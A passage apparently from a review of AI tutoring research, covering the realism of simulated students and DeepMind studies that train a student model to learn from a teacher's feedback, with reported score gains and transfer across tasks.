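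A simulated student can also be a poor model of a person. Adak and colleagues report that, in comparisons, simulated students have differed from real ones in the mistakes they make, how they talk and how they learn, and that teachers find them unrealistically attentive. According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), it is hard to know whether a system developed with simulated students is reliable unless someone has thoroughly checked those students. One remedy is to train the simulator on records of real students, as in *StudentSim* (2026). Experts rated a tutor rewarded by this simulator as more accurate, better at guiding and more personalised than one rewarded by a model only told to act as a student. These too were ratings of the tutor, so the effect on learning remains unknown.

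### Training the student to learn from feedback

Two Google DeepMind projects keep the teacher fixed and train the student instead. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the answer or the results of software tests, and rewarded the student for reaching a correct solution during the conversation. Social meta-learning is a term from psychology for learning how to learn from others. A student trained on mathematics also became better at using feedback on programming problems, and vice versa. The student kept improving over ten turns, although it had trained with at most four. Using a stronger teacher during training made little difference.

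Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, point out that this approach needs no meta-gradients, because the student learns in context during the inner loop. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics alone. With a teacher's feedback, its average score on visual puzzles, programming and language puzzles rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers left it unchanged. The trained model also did better in a maze and a word-grouping game, where it had no teacher. The student's skill at learning therefore transferred to a wider range of tasks than either tutor's skill at teaching has been shown to.
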